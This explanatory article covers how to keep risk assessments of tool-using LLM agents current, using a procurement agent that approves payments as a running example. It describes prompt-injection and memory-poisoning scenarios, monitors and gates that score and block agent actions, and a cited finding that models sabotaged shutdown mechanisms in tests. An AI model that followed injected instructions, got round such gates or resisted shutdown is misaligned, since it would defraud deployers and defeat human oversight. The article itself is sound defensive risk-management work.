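# Continuous risk assessment for LLM agents that use tools and work with other agents

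## What a risk assessment of an agent covers and why it goes out of date

Continuous risk assessment for LLM agents means keeping a judgement about the harm an AI agent might do up to date as the agent and its surroundings change. A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, which are outside programs or services such as email, a database or a payment system. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and holds its logs. A careful deployer assesses an agent before putting it into service and approves one version, called the baseline, with particular tools, permissions and goals. Any part of the agent can change afterwards, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge, and specialists disagree about how best to keep the assessment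 current.

### How an agent works

A language model without tools can only produce text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, described how such a model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. In an agent, ordinary software around the model carries out the steps instead. The software sends the model a text that contains the deployer's standing instructions, the goal and a description of each available tool. The model generates either an answer or a request to use one of the tools. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model for the next step. The whole sequence, from the start of a task to its end, is called an episode.

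In May 2026 the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on such systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They count the model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows among an agent's parts. Memory is stored text that carries over from earlier work. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of the task. Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can reach, and they work best when software outside the model enforces them. A model can generate a request for any payment, but outside checks can stop the payment from going through. The agencies also warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because models generate text partly at random. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence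 of how often an agent goes wrong.

Developers used to write a separate connection for each tool, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP's maintainers (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they released the current version on 28 July 2026. The application that contains the model is the host, and it connects to servers that each offer some tools or data. Under the MCP specification (*Architecture*, 2026), the host controls which connections to permit and enforces consent and security policy, while a server receives only the context it needs and cannot read the whole conversation.

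A server describes each tool with a name, a plain-language description and the format of its inputs. The host collects these descriptions into one catalogue for the model to choose from. The catalogue can change while the agent is in use. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a server can notify connected applications when it adds or modifies tools, but only if they have asked for such notices. The catalogue also doesn't contain the program behind each tool, so a supplier could rewrite that program without changing the tool's name or description.

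In April 2025, Google published a companion standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), for work that passes between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) sets out its four objects: a card listing what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with a status, the messages that the agents exchange, and the artifact that the task produces. The designers assumed that agents are opaque to each other, so each sees its partner's card and the progress of the task but not its partner's tools, memory, model or plan. A deployer's knowledge therefore ends at a handoff, the point at which one agent passes work, data or instructions to another.

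All the text an agent reads reaches the model through the same channel, which makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider puts instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent will follow them. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a phishing email that induces an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the problem to the models themselves, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

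The harm an injected sentence can do depends on the system around the model, so an assessment of the model alone would miss differences in risk between systems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observed that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

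### A procurement agent in three versions

The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical agent that handles procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

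A simpler agent of the same kind serves as a running example. Version 1 reads contracts and drafts emails, which an employee checks and sends. Version 2 can also approve payments of up to £1,000. Version 3 also receives messages from suppliers' agents. The three versions and all their numbers are illustrative.

### What "risk" means here

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew much of their material from nuclear power, but their definition carries over to agents with little strain. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events gives a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

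R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the formula of probability times consequence because it can give the same result for very different risks. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that version 2 of the procurement agent approves one duplicate invoice for £1,000, and a 0.05% chance that injected text leads it to approve 200 false invoices, for £200,000 in all, before anyone notices. The expected loss is £100 in both cases, but a small company could absorb the duplicate invoice and might not survive the fraud. Kaplan and Garrick would instead order the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst one down. If the two scenarios exclude each other, the chance of losing at least £1,000 is 10.05% and the chance of losing at least £200,000 is 0.05%. With more scenarios, these points form a risk curve, which keeps small, likely losses distinct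 from large, unlikely ones.

Nobody would know those percentages exactly. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which repeated trials could measure, from a probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. In their fuller definition, an analyst attaches a probability curve to each frequency, and the curve is wide when there is little evidence and narrows as evidence accumulates. Many assessments don't include such curves. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts numerical results with qualitative ones that call a risk "small" or bigger than another. Qualitative results may be enough for a first approval, but they make it harder to tell six months later whether the risk has changed.

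The list of scenarios will never be complete. Kaplan and Garrick therefore added a category for everything the analysts had not thought of and estimated its frequency like any other, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The main evidence is that no such event has occurred so far. For a power station, that record may cover many similar plants over many years. An agent's record may cover a few months with a model that the developer has since replaced, so it is much less clear how much weight the record deserves.

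Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advised analysts to begin by writing down the "as-planned" scenario, a clear description of events when nothing goes wrong. For example, version 1 of an agent reads a contract that is about to expire and drafts a renewal letter, which an employee corrects and sends. Anything that can go wrong is a departure from that description. Once the agent can approve payments, the description is no longer accurate, and both it and the list of departures need revision.

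After answering the three questions, a deployer still has to decide whether to run the agent. *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides risk assessment into identifying scenarios, analysing their likelihood and consequences, and evaluating the results against the organisation's criteria. Problems can arise at one step and not the others. A deployer may estimate the risks of the listed scenarios well but have a poor list, or agree with an auditor on every number and disagree about what to accept. Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option with its costs and benefits, and that it stops being acceptable if someone can reduce it at small cost. The risk from an approved agent can therefore become unacceptable when a cheap new safeguard becomes available, even if the agent has not changed.

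### What changes after approval

The changes below affect different parts of the answer, though most of them touch more than one.

| What changes | How it alters the answers to the three questions |
|---|---|
| Goal | A new goal, such as cutting costs where the old one was renewing contracts on time, favours different actions and so adds scenarios that the first assessment had no reason to list. |
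| Tools | A new tool adds things that can happen, while a rewritten tool can make existing scenarios more or less likely. |
| Permissions | Wider permissions turn errors into actions and raise the consequences: a wrong figure costs little in a draft email and up to £1,000 in a payment approval. |
| Model | A new model can shift the likelihood of every scenario at once, in either direction, and may be capable of actions that the old one could not carry out. |
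| Memory | Stored text influences later episodes, so one false entry, such as a supplier's bank details, can make the same error likely again and again. |
| Other agents | A new partner agent brings inputs that the deployer has not examined and can carry the agent's own errors further, which affects all three answers. |
| Users | New users make different requests, and some may have motives the first users lacked, so likelihoods shift and scenarios of deliberate harm can appear. |

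These changes also interact. Version 3 keeps the £1,000 payment limit from version 2, but it lets suppliers' agents send text to a system that approves payments. The fraud that had a 0.05% chance in version 2 may now be several times as likely, and a reviewer who looked only at permissions would miss this.

A deployer will know about many of these changes because it makes them, but others happen elsewhere. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends Kaplan and Garrick's triplets to cover changes to a running agent and incomplete records of its behaviour. Its method uses old logs to estimate the risk of a proposed change and assumes that nothing else changes. An undeclared change to a tool, to the computing system that runs the model, or to a model that keeps its old name breaks this assumption, and the logged steps no longer represent the agent in use. The logs alone cannot rule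 this out. Drift, a change in an agent's behaviour from its baseline whether or not anyone changed the agent on purpose, may therefore begin outside the deployer's organisation.

An assessment can also go out of date when people learn something new. Risk, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, depends on what people know as well as on what they do. They recalled a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, if a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in a contract, the last assessment of version 1 of the procurement agent rests on outdated evidence, even though the agent has not changed.

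### Three meanings of "continuous"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2011), took "continuous" and "ongoing" to mean that organisations assess their controls and risks often enough to support security decisions, not that assessment never stops. Its later wording, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, adds that different controls may need different monitoring frequencies. The definition does not specify what should prompt an assessment. People use "continuous" in at least three ways when discussing risk assessment for agents.

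Re-assessment means repeating a risk assessment because time has passed or something has changed. Assessment on a schedule repeats all or part of the work at fixed intervals, such as every quarter. It can uncover changes that nobody announced, but with a quarterly schedule this may happen up to three months late. Assessment on each change is prompted by events such as a new model, a new tool or a higher payment limit. It gives the deployer an answer before the change takes effect, provided that someone knows the change is coming.

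Assessment at each action happens while the agent runs. A monitor (a program or second model) scores a proposed action for risk, and a gate uses the score to allow the action, refuse it or stop the episode. For version 2, the monitor would check each payment before the money left. The Five Eyes agencies warn that if software evaluates an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision long after the grounds for it have gone. But a monitor covers less than a full assessment. It can find that one payment looks ordinary without showing that the agent should have the authority to make payments at all.

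A deployer can repeat different parts of a risk assessment at different intervals. For example, it might check authorisation at every payment, test the agent at every model release and revise the list of scenarios once a year.

### Five views on keeping an assessment current

Most people combine five methods but disagree about which should carry the most weight. The Five Eyes agencies recommend measures that fit all five. One view is that developers and deployers should assess an agent before release and again at set triggers, which are events or measurements that oblige them to re-assess. Another is that they should test every change against the baseline before it goes live, since even a small change can invalidate an earlier result. Others favour scoring risk while the agent runs, because many dangers depend on the particular action and its circumstances, which no one can fully foresee.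 Others would assess the whole system of agents, because harm can arise at the handoffs between agents that each behave acceptably alone. The fifth view is that deployers should limit the agent's authority, so that a wrong risk estimate matters less.

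## The view that agents should be assessed before release and again at set triggers

A full risk assessment takes skilled people, time and an agent that doesn't change during the assessment. The assessors must understand the company's payments and contracts as well as the model, and they must think like someone who wants to steal from the company. Supporters of this view conclude that a deployer should do a full assessment before release, when it can still redesign the agent cheaply, and repeat it whenever a trigger occurs. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, also starts with assessment. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the first of the framework's four dimensions is to "assess and bound the risks upfront".

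A set trigger makes someone responsible for repeating the assessment. For example, a company can require its finance director to order a new assessment before an agent gets any new power to spend money, and an auditor can check whether that happened. A company that only resolves to keep its assessment under review can ignore it for a year without breaking a rule. With set triggers, staff also know when they can leave an assessment alone, which matters in an organisation with many agents. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that a tailored, in-depth assessment of every system is possible as a stopgap but "unsustainable in the long run".

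### Threat modelling

Security specialists usually begin an assessment with threat modelling, a structured search for ways an attacker could cause harm. The following example shows how they might do this for version 3 of the procurement agent, which approves payments of up to £1,000 and receives messages from suppliers' agents.

1. List the assets, meaning what the company could lose. These include money, confidential contracts, suppliers' bank details and the passwords that open the payment system.
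2. List the entry points, or routes by which outside text or code reaches the agent. Contracts, emails, tool descriptions, memory and messages from suppliers' agents all count.
3. Describe the attackers and what they can already do. A dishonest supplier can send a contract without breaking into anything, and an employee in accounts may be able to change the agent's instructions.
4. Join these into scenarios. For example, a supplier hides a sentence in a contract, the agent stores a false bank account in its memory, and it later approves payments to that account.
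5. Choose controls that make each scenario less likely or less costly. Here, an employee could confirm every new bank account by telephone.

Analysts have to imagine scenarios in the fourth step, so they check them against public catalogues. One is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, produced with more than 100 contributors. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, names the ten entries, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* briefly defines them. The examples below are illustrative.

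| OWASP entry | What it could look like in version 3 |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a contract turns the agent from checking prices to approving them. |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses the ordinary payment tool to pay one invoice twice. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access rights that it inherited from a finance manager's account. |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The maker of an invoice-reading tool sends out a compromised update. |
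| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent to run a program. |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account enters the agent's memory and affects later payments. |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An outsider alters a message from a supplier's agent on its way. |
| Cascading failures | A supplier's agent reports a wrong quantity, the procurement agent approves the bill, and the accounts carry the error further. |
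| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee sends a letter she would normally have questioned because the agent's explanation is persuasive. |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues savings in ways the company never approved. |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as getting in or taking data out) and technique (how the attacker does it). An analyst can use the OWASP list to find missing types of scenario and ATLAS to fill in their steps. A new technique in ATLAS or a new edition of the OWASP list can also be a trigger for a deployer to review its scenarios, even when its agent has not changed.

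Threat modelling starts from attackers, so it can neglect honest mistakes, which system-theoretic hazard analysis handles better. Khoo and colleagues also consider threat modelling too complex for many developers without security training.

### From capabilities to controls

Khoo and colleagues designed the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework for central teams that oversee many agents. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Singapore's national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore’s governance framework for agentic AI*.

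ARC traces risks to an agent's components (model, tools, instructions and memory), to the design of the system (how agents connect, who may do what, and what the logs record) and to the system's capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out on its own. Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities over individual tools because several search tools can do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. Separate controls for each tool would soon be out of date.

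They sort capabilities into three classes:

- Cognitive capabilities are planning and managing goals, delegating to other agents, and choosing tools.
- Interaction capabilities are conversation, work with images, audio and video, official communication, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer through its screen, and use of other programming interfaces.
- Operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and managing computer systems.

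"Official communication" means sending messages on the organisation's behalf without human oversight, so version 1 of the procurement agent does not have it, because an employee checks its drafts. Version 3 does have "business transactions", because that term covers payments within authorised limits.

Each risk in ARC's register combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or other resource may malfunction. For example, an agent with the capability to manage data (the source) may send a database too many queries (a failure of the agent) and overload it (the harm). Of the 46 risks in the draft register, 18 come from components and design, and assessors consider these for every system. The other 28 come from particular capabilities.

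The register then links each risk to controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt level 1, and should consider level 2 for high-risk systems. For unauthorised transactions, the suggested controls include asking a user to confirm each transaction and limiting the agent to proposing payments, which a separate program carries out.

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* sets out four steps for a development team. The team identifies the system's capabilities, scores the associated risks, adopts or adapts controls for those that matter, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Impact and likelihood each get a score from 1 to 5, and the organisation sets the threshold above which a risk needs controls. In GovTech's example, a team assessing a fact-checking system with six agents scored 35 risks and kept six, most of them involving unreliable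 sources or prompt injection. The team also named three risks that would remain after the controls and promised to review them "periodically", but it set no date or trigger for the review.

That vagueness weakens ARC as a method of re-assessment, but a deployer could easily fix it. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare their system's capabilities on a simple form, which a central team checks. The deployer could treat any change to that form as a trigger.

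There is still no evidence that ARC reduces harm. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been evaluated empirically, and one of their worked examples does not match the published risk register. The example, a research assistant, lists ten relevant risks, including numbers 53 and 54, but the register stops at 46. The example apparently relied on a longer version. A deployer that re-assesses an agent against a revised register could make the same mistake, so it should record which version it used.

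### What changes between version 1 and version 3

The table applies ARC to the procurement agent, with illustrative scores for impact and then likelihood. A risk needs controls if it scores at least 3 on both.

| Risk | Version 1 | Version 3 | Controls that version 3 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through files or data | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | Scan outside files and check inputs for hidden instructions. |
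| Excessive permissions | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | Grant only the permissions that the task requires. |
| Unauthorised transactions | Does not apply | 4, 3 | Confirm transactions, and let a separate program make the payments. |
| Leaked payment credentials | Does not apply | 5, 2 | None, because likelihood is below the threshold. |
| Errors that spread between agents | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Fix the format of messages between agents and add automatic cut-offs. |
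| Tampering with messages between agents | 1, 1 | 4, 3 | Encrypt messages and verify each agent's identity. |

In version 1, an employee reads every draft, so no risk in the table needs controls. In version 3, five of the six risks do. Prompt injection is no more likely than before, but it can now lead to a payment. Delegation is not on the list because version 3 only receives messages. If the company later let it assign work to suppliers' agents, two more risks would apply.

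The threshold excludes the leaked credentials because the assessor considers a leak unlikely, even though it could be ruinous. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve would have kept this risk visible because it separates rare disasters from small, frequent losses. ARC reduces the problem by making its level 0 controls compulsory and by having assessors judge the likelihood of an attack partly by how easily someone could repeat it, which tends to raise the score for prompt injection. A deployer could also require controls for every risk with an impact of 5.

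The most worrying scenario in version 3 is a payment prompted by hidden instructions in a message from a supplier's agent, and it has no row of its own. Khoo and colleagues leave risks from such combinations to the end, among the residual risks, so the scenario is assessed only if an assessor thinks of it. GovTech's software for applying the framework, *ARCvisor* (2025), deliberately keeps human decisions in the process.

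A shorter checklist would take less work but might miss the change altogether. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks seven questions, such as whether the agent keeps a clear record of its actions and whether anyone has tested it against prompt injection. A deployer could truthfully answer yes to all seven for both version 1 and version 3. The questions help find missing controls, which is closer to what Google intended, but the risk can change while the answers stay the same.

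### The Berkeley Profile and a criticism of it

In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile through UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes the Profile in detail.

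The Berkeley team asks organisations to place each agent on a scale from L0, where a human has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and permissions tied to their roles. A move up the scale would be a natural trigger for re-assessment. The team also wants evaluators to compare an agent's current and past performance, and to test it during partial system failures and under tight deadlines. After a shutdown, the organisation should find the cause and decide on repairs before restarting the agent, so every shutdown leads to a partial re-assessment.

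Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* agrees that the Profile identifies real risks but argues that its controls on checkpoints, shutdown and permissions assume that the problem they address does not exist.

The Profile recommends human checkpoints after an agent has run unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other programs. The critic argues that the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. For example, if the checkpoint comes at the fiftieth call, version 3 could have approved forty false invoices before anyone looks. Shutdown may also fail. The Profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100, and stopping one agent does not stop others to which it has already passed work. The critic also argues that permissions fixed in advance suit static systems better than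 agents, which choose tools and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment. The critic instead proposes their own catalogue of 48 controls, including human approval before sensitive actions and limits on how often an agent can act and how much it can spend.

Some of this criticism is unfair to the Profile. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley team also recommends checking an agent's plan before execution, requiring human review of high-risk actions, and preventing agents from circumventing shutdown. The software around the model carries out each tool request separately and can hold any of them, so the critic goes too far in claiming that agents do not act in discrete steps between which someone could insert a checkpoint. Human approval before a sensitive action, which the critic favours, depends on that ability to hold a request.

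The point about timing is stronger. A trigger that counts calls or minutes will often react after the event. This is tolerable when the trigger leads to a re-assessment, since a review next week can still reduce the agent's permissions. But it doesn't help with a payment that has already left the account, so a deployer that relies on triggers will need some other control over actions it cannot undo. The Berkeley team concedes that agents may take too many actions, too quickly, for people to review directly, and that methods for measuring unexpected group behaviour remain underdeveloped.

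### Triggers in developers' safety policies

The companies that train the most capable models have written triggers for re-assessment into their safety policies. These policies cover catastrophic harm, such as help with making biological weapons, so a deployer cannot use them to decide when to re-assess a procurement agent. They are still useful as examples of how a company words a trigger when it has strong reasons to re-assess but is also under strong commercial pressure not to delay.

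Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. Anthropic undertakes to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must also publish an analysis of an individual model between reports in two circumstances:

- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
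- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Regular reports complement the analyses triggered by events because they can cover a model that never seemed different enough to need its own analysis. Much still depends on the word "significantly", which Anthropic interprets for itself. The policy provides for an outside review of procedure about once a year, but it requires outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning only in some cases, such as when the report covers a model above a high capability threshold and has substantial redactions.

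Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy bound the company more tightly. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version set out capability levels with safeguards for each, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental principle. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said so. Both points can be true, and they show a weakness in self-imposed triggers. The company that has to obey them can also rewrite them, whereas legal duties to re-assess are harder to drop.

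OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set different triggers for reassessing their models. One trigger in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, if the change means that an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. This trigger is the closest to what the deployer of an agent needs, because new tools can make the same model more dangerous. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models each time the effective computing power behind them had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training). Both companies revise these documents, so these rules may not describe their practice in late 2026.

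All such policies have difficulty with sudden jumps in capability. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A series of results well below a threshold is reassuring only if capability grows fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A pre-release test that measured the right thing could still find a jump after it had happened, but there might be little time to prepare safeguards.

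A company can also pause releases without waiting for a trigger. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The two triggers for analysing an individual model require Anthropic to publish its reasoning but do not by themselves require a pause.

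### Small changes that add up

The main weakness of this view is that a series of changes, each too small to trigger a re-assessment, can add up to a large one. Suppose a company re-assesses its agent only when a change raises the estimated risk by at least 10% over the previous version. It makes one change a month, and each raises the risk by 8%. No change reaches the trigger, but after a year the risk is 1.08¹² ≈ 2.5 times what it was.

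The increases may not look like increases in risk. For example, the company might raise version 2's payment limit from £1,000 to £1,500, let the agent remember suppliers' bank details between episodes, and have it read invoices directly from email attachments. The agent could already make payments and read files, so its list of capabilities under ARC may stay the same. But it could now remember a false bank account from one attachment and send a series of larger payments there. ARC's five-point scale can also hide gradual change, because a likelihood can double and still be scored 3.

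A company can avoid much of the problem by comparing each new version with the baseline rather than with the previous version. In the example above, the second monthly change would bring the total increase to about 17% and set off the trigger. Anthropic's policy includes a version of this rule, since it compares a new model with those whose risks Anthropic has analysed, not simply with the last one released. Google DeepMind's sixfold rule also let small increases add up until they reached the threshold.

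Comparing an agent with its baseline also lets a deployer detect the combined effect of changes that are often too small to measure individually. If an agent fails in 1% of test episodes, an 8% increase takes the rate to 1.08%. A tester would need roughly 250,000 episodes of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. After a year of such changes, the rate would be about 2.5%, and about 1,200 episodes of each version would be enough.

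This still requires someone to run the comparison, and it works less well for harms that are too rare or too costly to reproduce in tests. A company can therefore add cruder triggers, such as a reassessment after every ten minor changes of any kind. It also needs to reassess on a fixed schedule, because its count will miss changes that suppliers don't announce. If such a change is equally likely on any day, a quarterly assessment will begin about six and a half weeks after it on average.

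## The view that every change should be tested before it goes live

A company that tests every change does not have to decide beforehand which changes matter. Software teams have worked this way for years. When a programmer edits a payroll program, a server automatically runs tests and rejects the edit if any fail, however trivial the edit looks. Supporters of this view would treat an agent the same way. They consider a reworded instruction, a new tool, a stricter gate or a new model to be a release, which should not reach real users until it has passed its tests.

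The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on an agent. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes after changing only the low-level numerical routines that run the model, and 97 of them went differently. The company can't know whether the new behavior is more harmful without checking it.

Testing each change separately also makes failures easier to explain. If version 2 of the procurement agent starts paying invoices twice, and the only difference from last week is a new invoice-reading tool, the engineers know to check that tool first.

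### What a clean test proves

Imagine that a company runs a new version 300 times in a test environment and sees no harm. The true harm rate could still be above zero. If each run independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

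The company can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1%. For other large tests, the bound is close to three divided by the number of runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

If the procurement agent handles 200 invoices a week, a bound of 1% still allows for about two harmful payments a week. One harmful run in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further harm, to bring it back to 1%.

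The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the work the agent will do in deployment. Ten runs on each of 30 contracts show much more about how the agent handles those contracts than about how it will handle the next one. A test without attackers gives no upper bound on the harm that attackers might cause.

Repeating a test until it passes also makes the result unreliable. An agent with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test. If its engineers test five revisions that leave the harm rate unchanged, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%.

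Comparing two versions takes even more runs. A company needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the harm rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It therefore has a strong reason to reuse evidence it already has.

### Replaying old episodes under a new rule

AGENT-RISK, the log-based method of Zhao and colleagues, is designed to assess changes before they go live. In their main example, a monitor already scores every tool call, but the current gate lets all of them through. The company wants a new gate that blocks calls scoring above some threshold. The new gate could either end the episode at the first such call (a stopping gate) or refuse the call and let the agent try something else (a retry gate).

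The method takes each logged episode and uses the recorded scores to recompute what the new gate would have done at each step. It continues until the first step at which the old and new gates differ. Up to that point the log is as good as a live run, because the agent would have seen exactly the same things. Each episode then falls into one of three cases:

- **Agree.** The two gates never differ, so the logged outcome stands.
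- **Stop.** The new gate ends the episode. The company has to declare in advance what a stop counts as, which Zhao and colleagues call the stop value. In their experiments, a stopped episode was a failed task that kept any harm already done and added none.
- **Continue.** The new gate refuses the call and the agent carries on. Nothing in the log covers what the agent would do next.

The harm rate under the new gate is the sum of the three:

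P(harm) = P(harm and agree) + P(harm and stop) + P(harm and continue)

The log supplies the "agree" term, and the log and the stop value together supply the "stop" term. The "continue" term needs other evidence.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented episode of four steps, which the monitor scores at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate blocks anything above 0.94. Replay finds no difference at the first two steps and halts at the third, where the new gate would block a call that the old one let through. Three things remain open:

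- The cost of the stop is unknown, because the old gate never stopped anything. The company must declare it.
- The stop may or may not have prevented harm. Harm at the second step would already have happened, while harm at the fourth would not. A log that records only that harm occurred fits both stories.
- If the gate allows a retry, the agent's next action follows a refusal that appears in no log. The log can then give only a range, from no further harm to the worst the agent could do in its remaining steps.

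The value declared for stopped episodes can determine the result. In one set of 1,000 command-line episodes, replay estimated a harm rate of 0.039 under a stopping gate, and live runs gave 0.030. But the replay figure counts as harmless the 372 episodes that the gate would have stopped before any harm. If a stopped episode still led to harm with probability *p*, the rate would be 0.039 + 0.372*p*, which exceeds 0.10 once *p* passes about 0.16. This could easily happen with the procurement agent, because when the gate stops a payment, the invoice goes to an employee, who may pay it by hand.

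For the "continue" term, the company can save a copy of the agent's working environment before each high-scoring step. It can later restore the copy, refuse the call and let the agent carry on. It needs to run this replay only for episodes that the log doesn't settle.

Zhao and colleagues also derive the smallest number of reruns that could settle a decision. Say the log shows harm in 5% of episodes and leaves 40% open, and the company will accept harm in at most 25%. The open episodes can then have a harm rate of up to (0.25 − 0.05)/0.40 = 0.50. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of approving a bad gate and at least a 90% chance of approving a good one, it needs on average at least this many reruns:

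kl(0.90, 0.05) / kl(p, 0.50)

Here *p* is the true harm rate in the open episodes, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily data can distinguish a rate of *a* from a rate of *b*. The minimum is about 18 reruns if *p* is 0.25 and about 470 if *p* is 0.45. Imperfect copies also narrow the margin, so when *p* is 0.45 and the harm rate in restored runs could be wrong by five percentage points, no number of reruns can settle the question.

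The method assumes that nothing else changes. It also depends on the agent not anticipating the new gate, so the agent must behave exactly as it would without the gate until the gate acts.

### What the sandbox experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested AGENT-RISK mainly on agents that carry out tasks through the command line. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated so that mistakes do no damage elsewhere. The researchers defined harm as breaking one of four rules, for instance by connecting to the network or changing files outside the permitted folders. In the largest experiment, they logged 7,200 episodes in which every call went through, then estimated the harm under two retry gates. The looser gate would have blocked a call in 14% of the episodes and the stricter gate in 41%.

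| Source of the harm rate | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Log plus targeted reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live runs with the gate | 0.288 | 0.165 |

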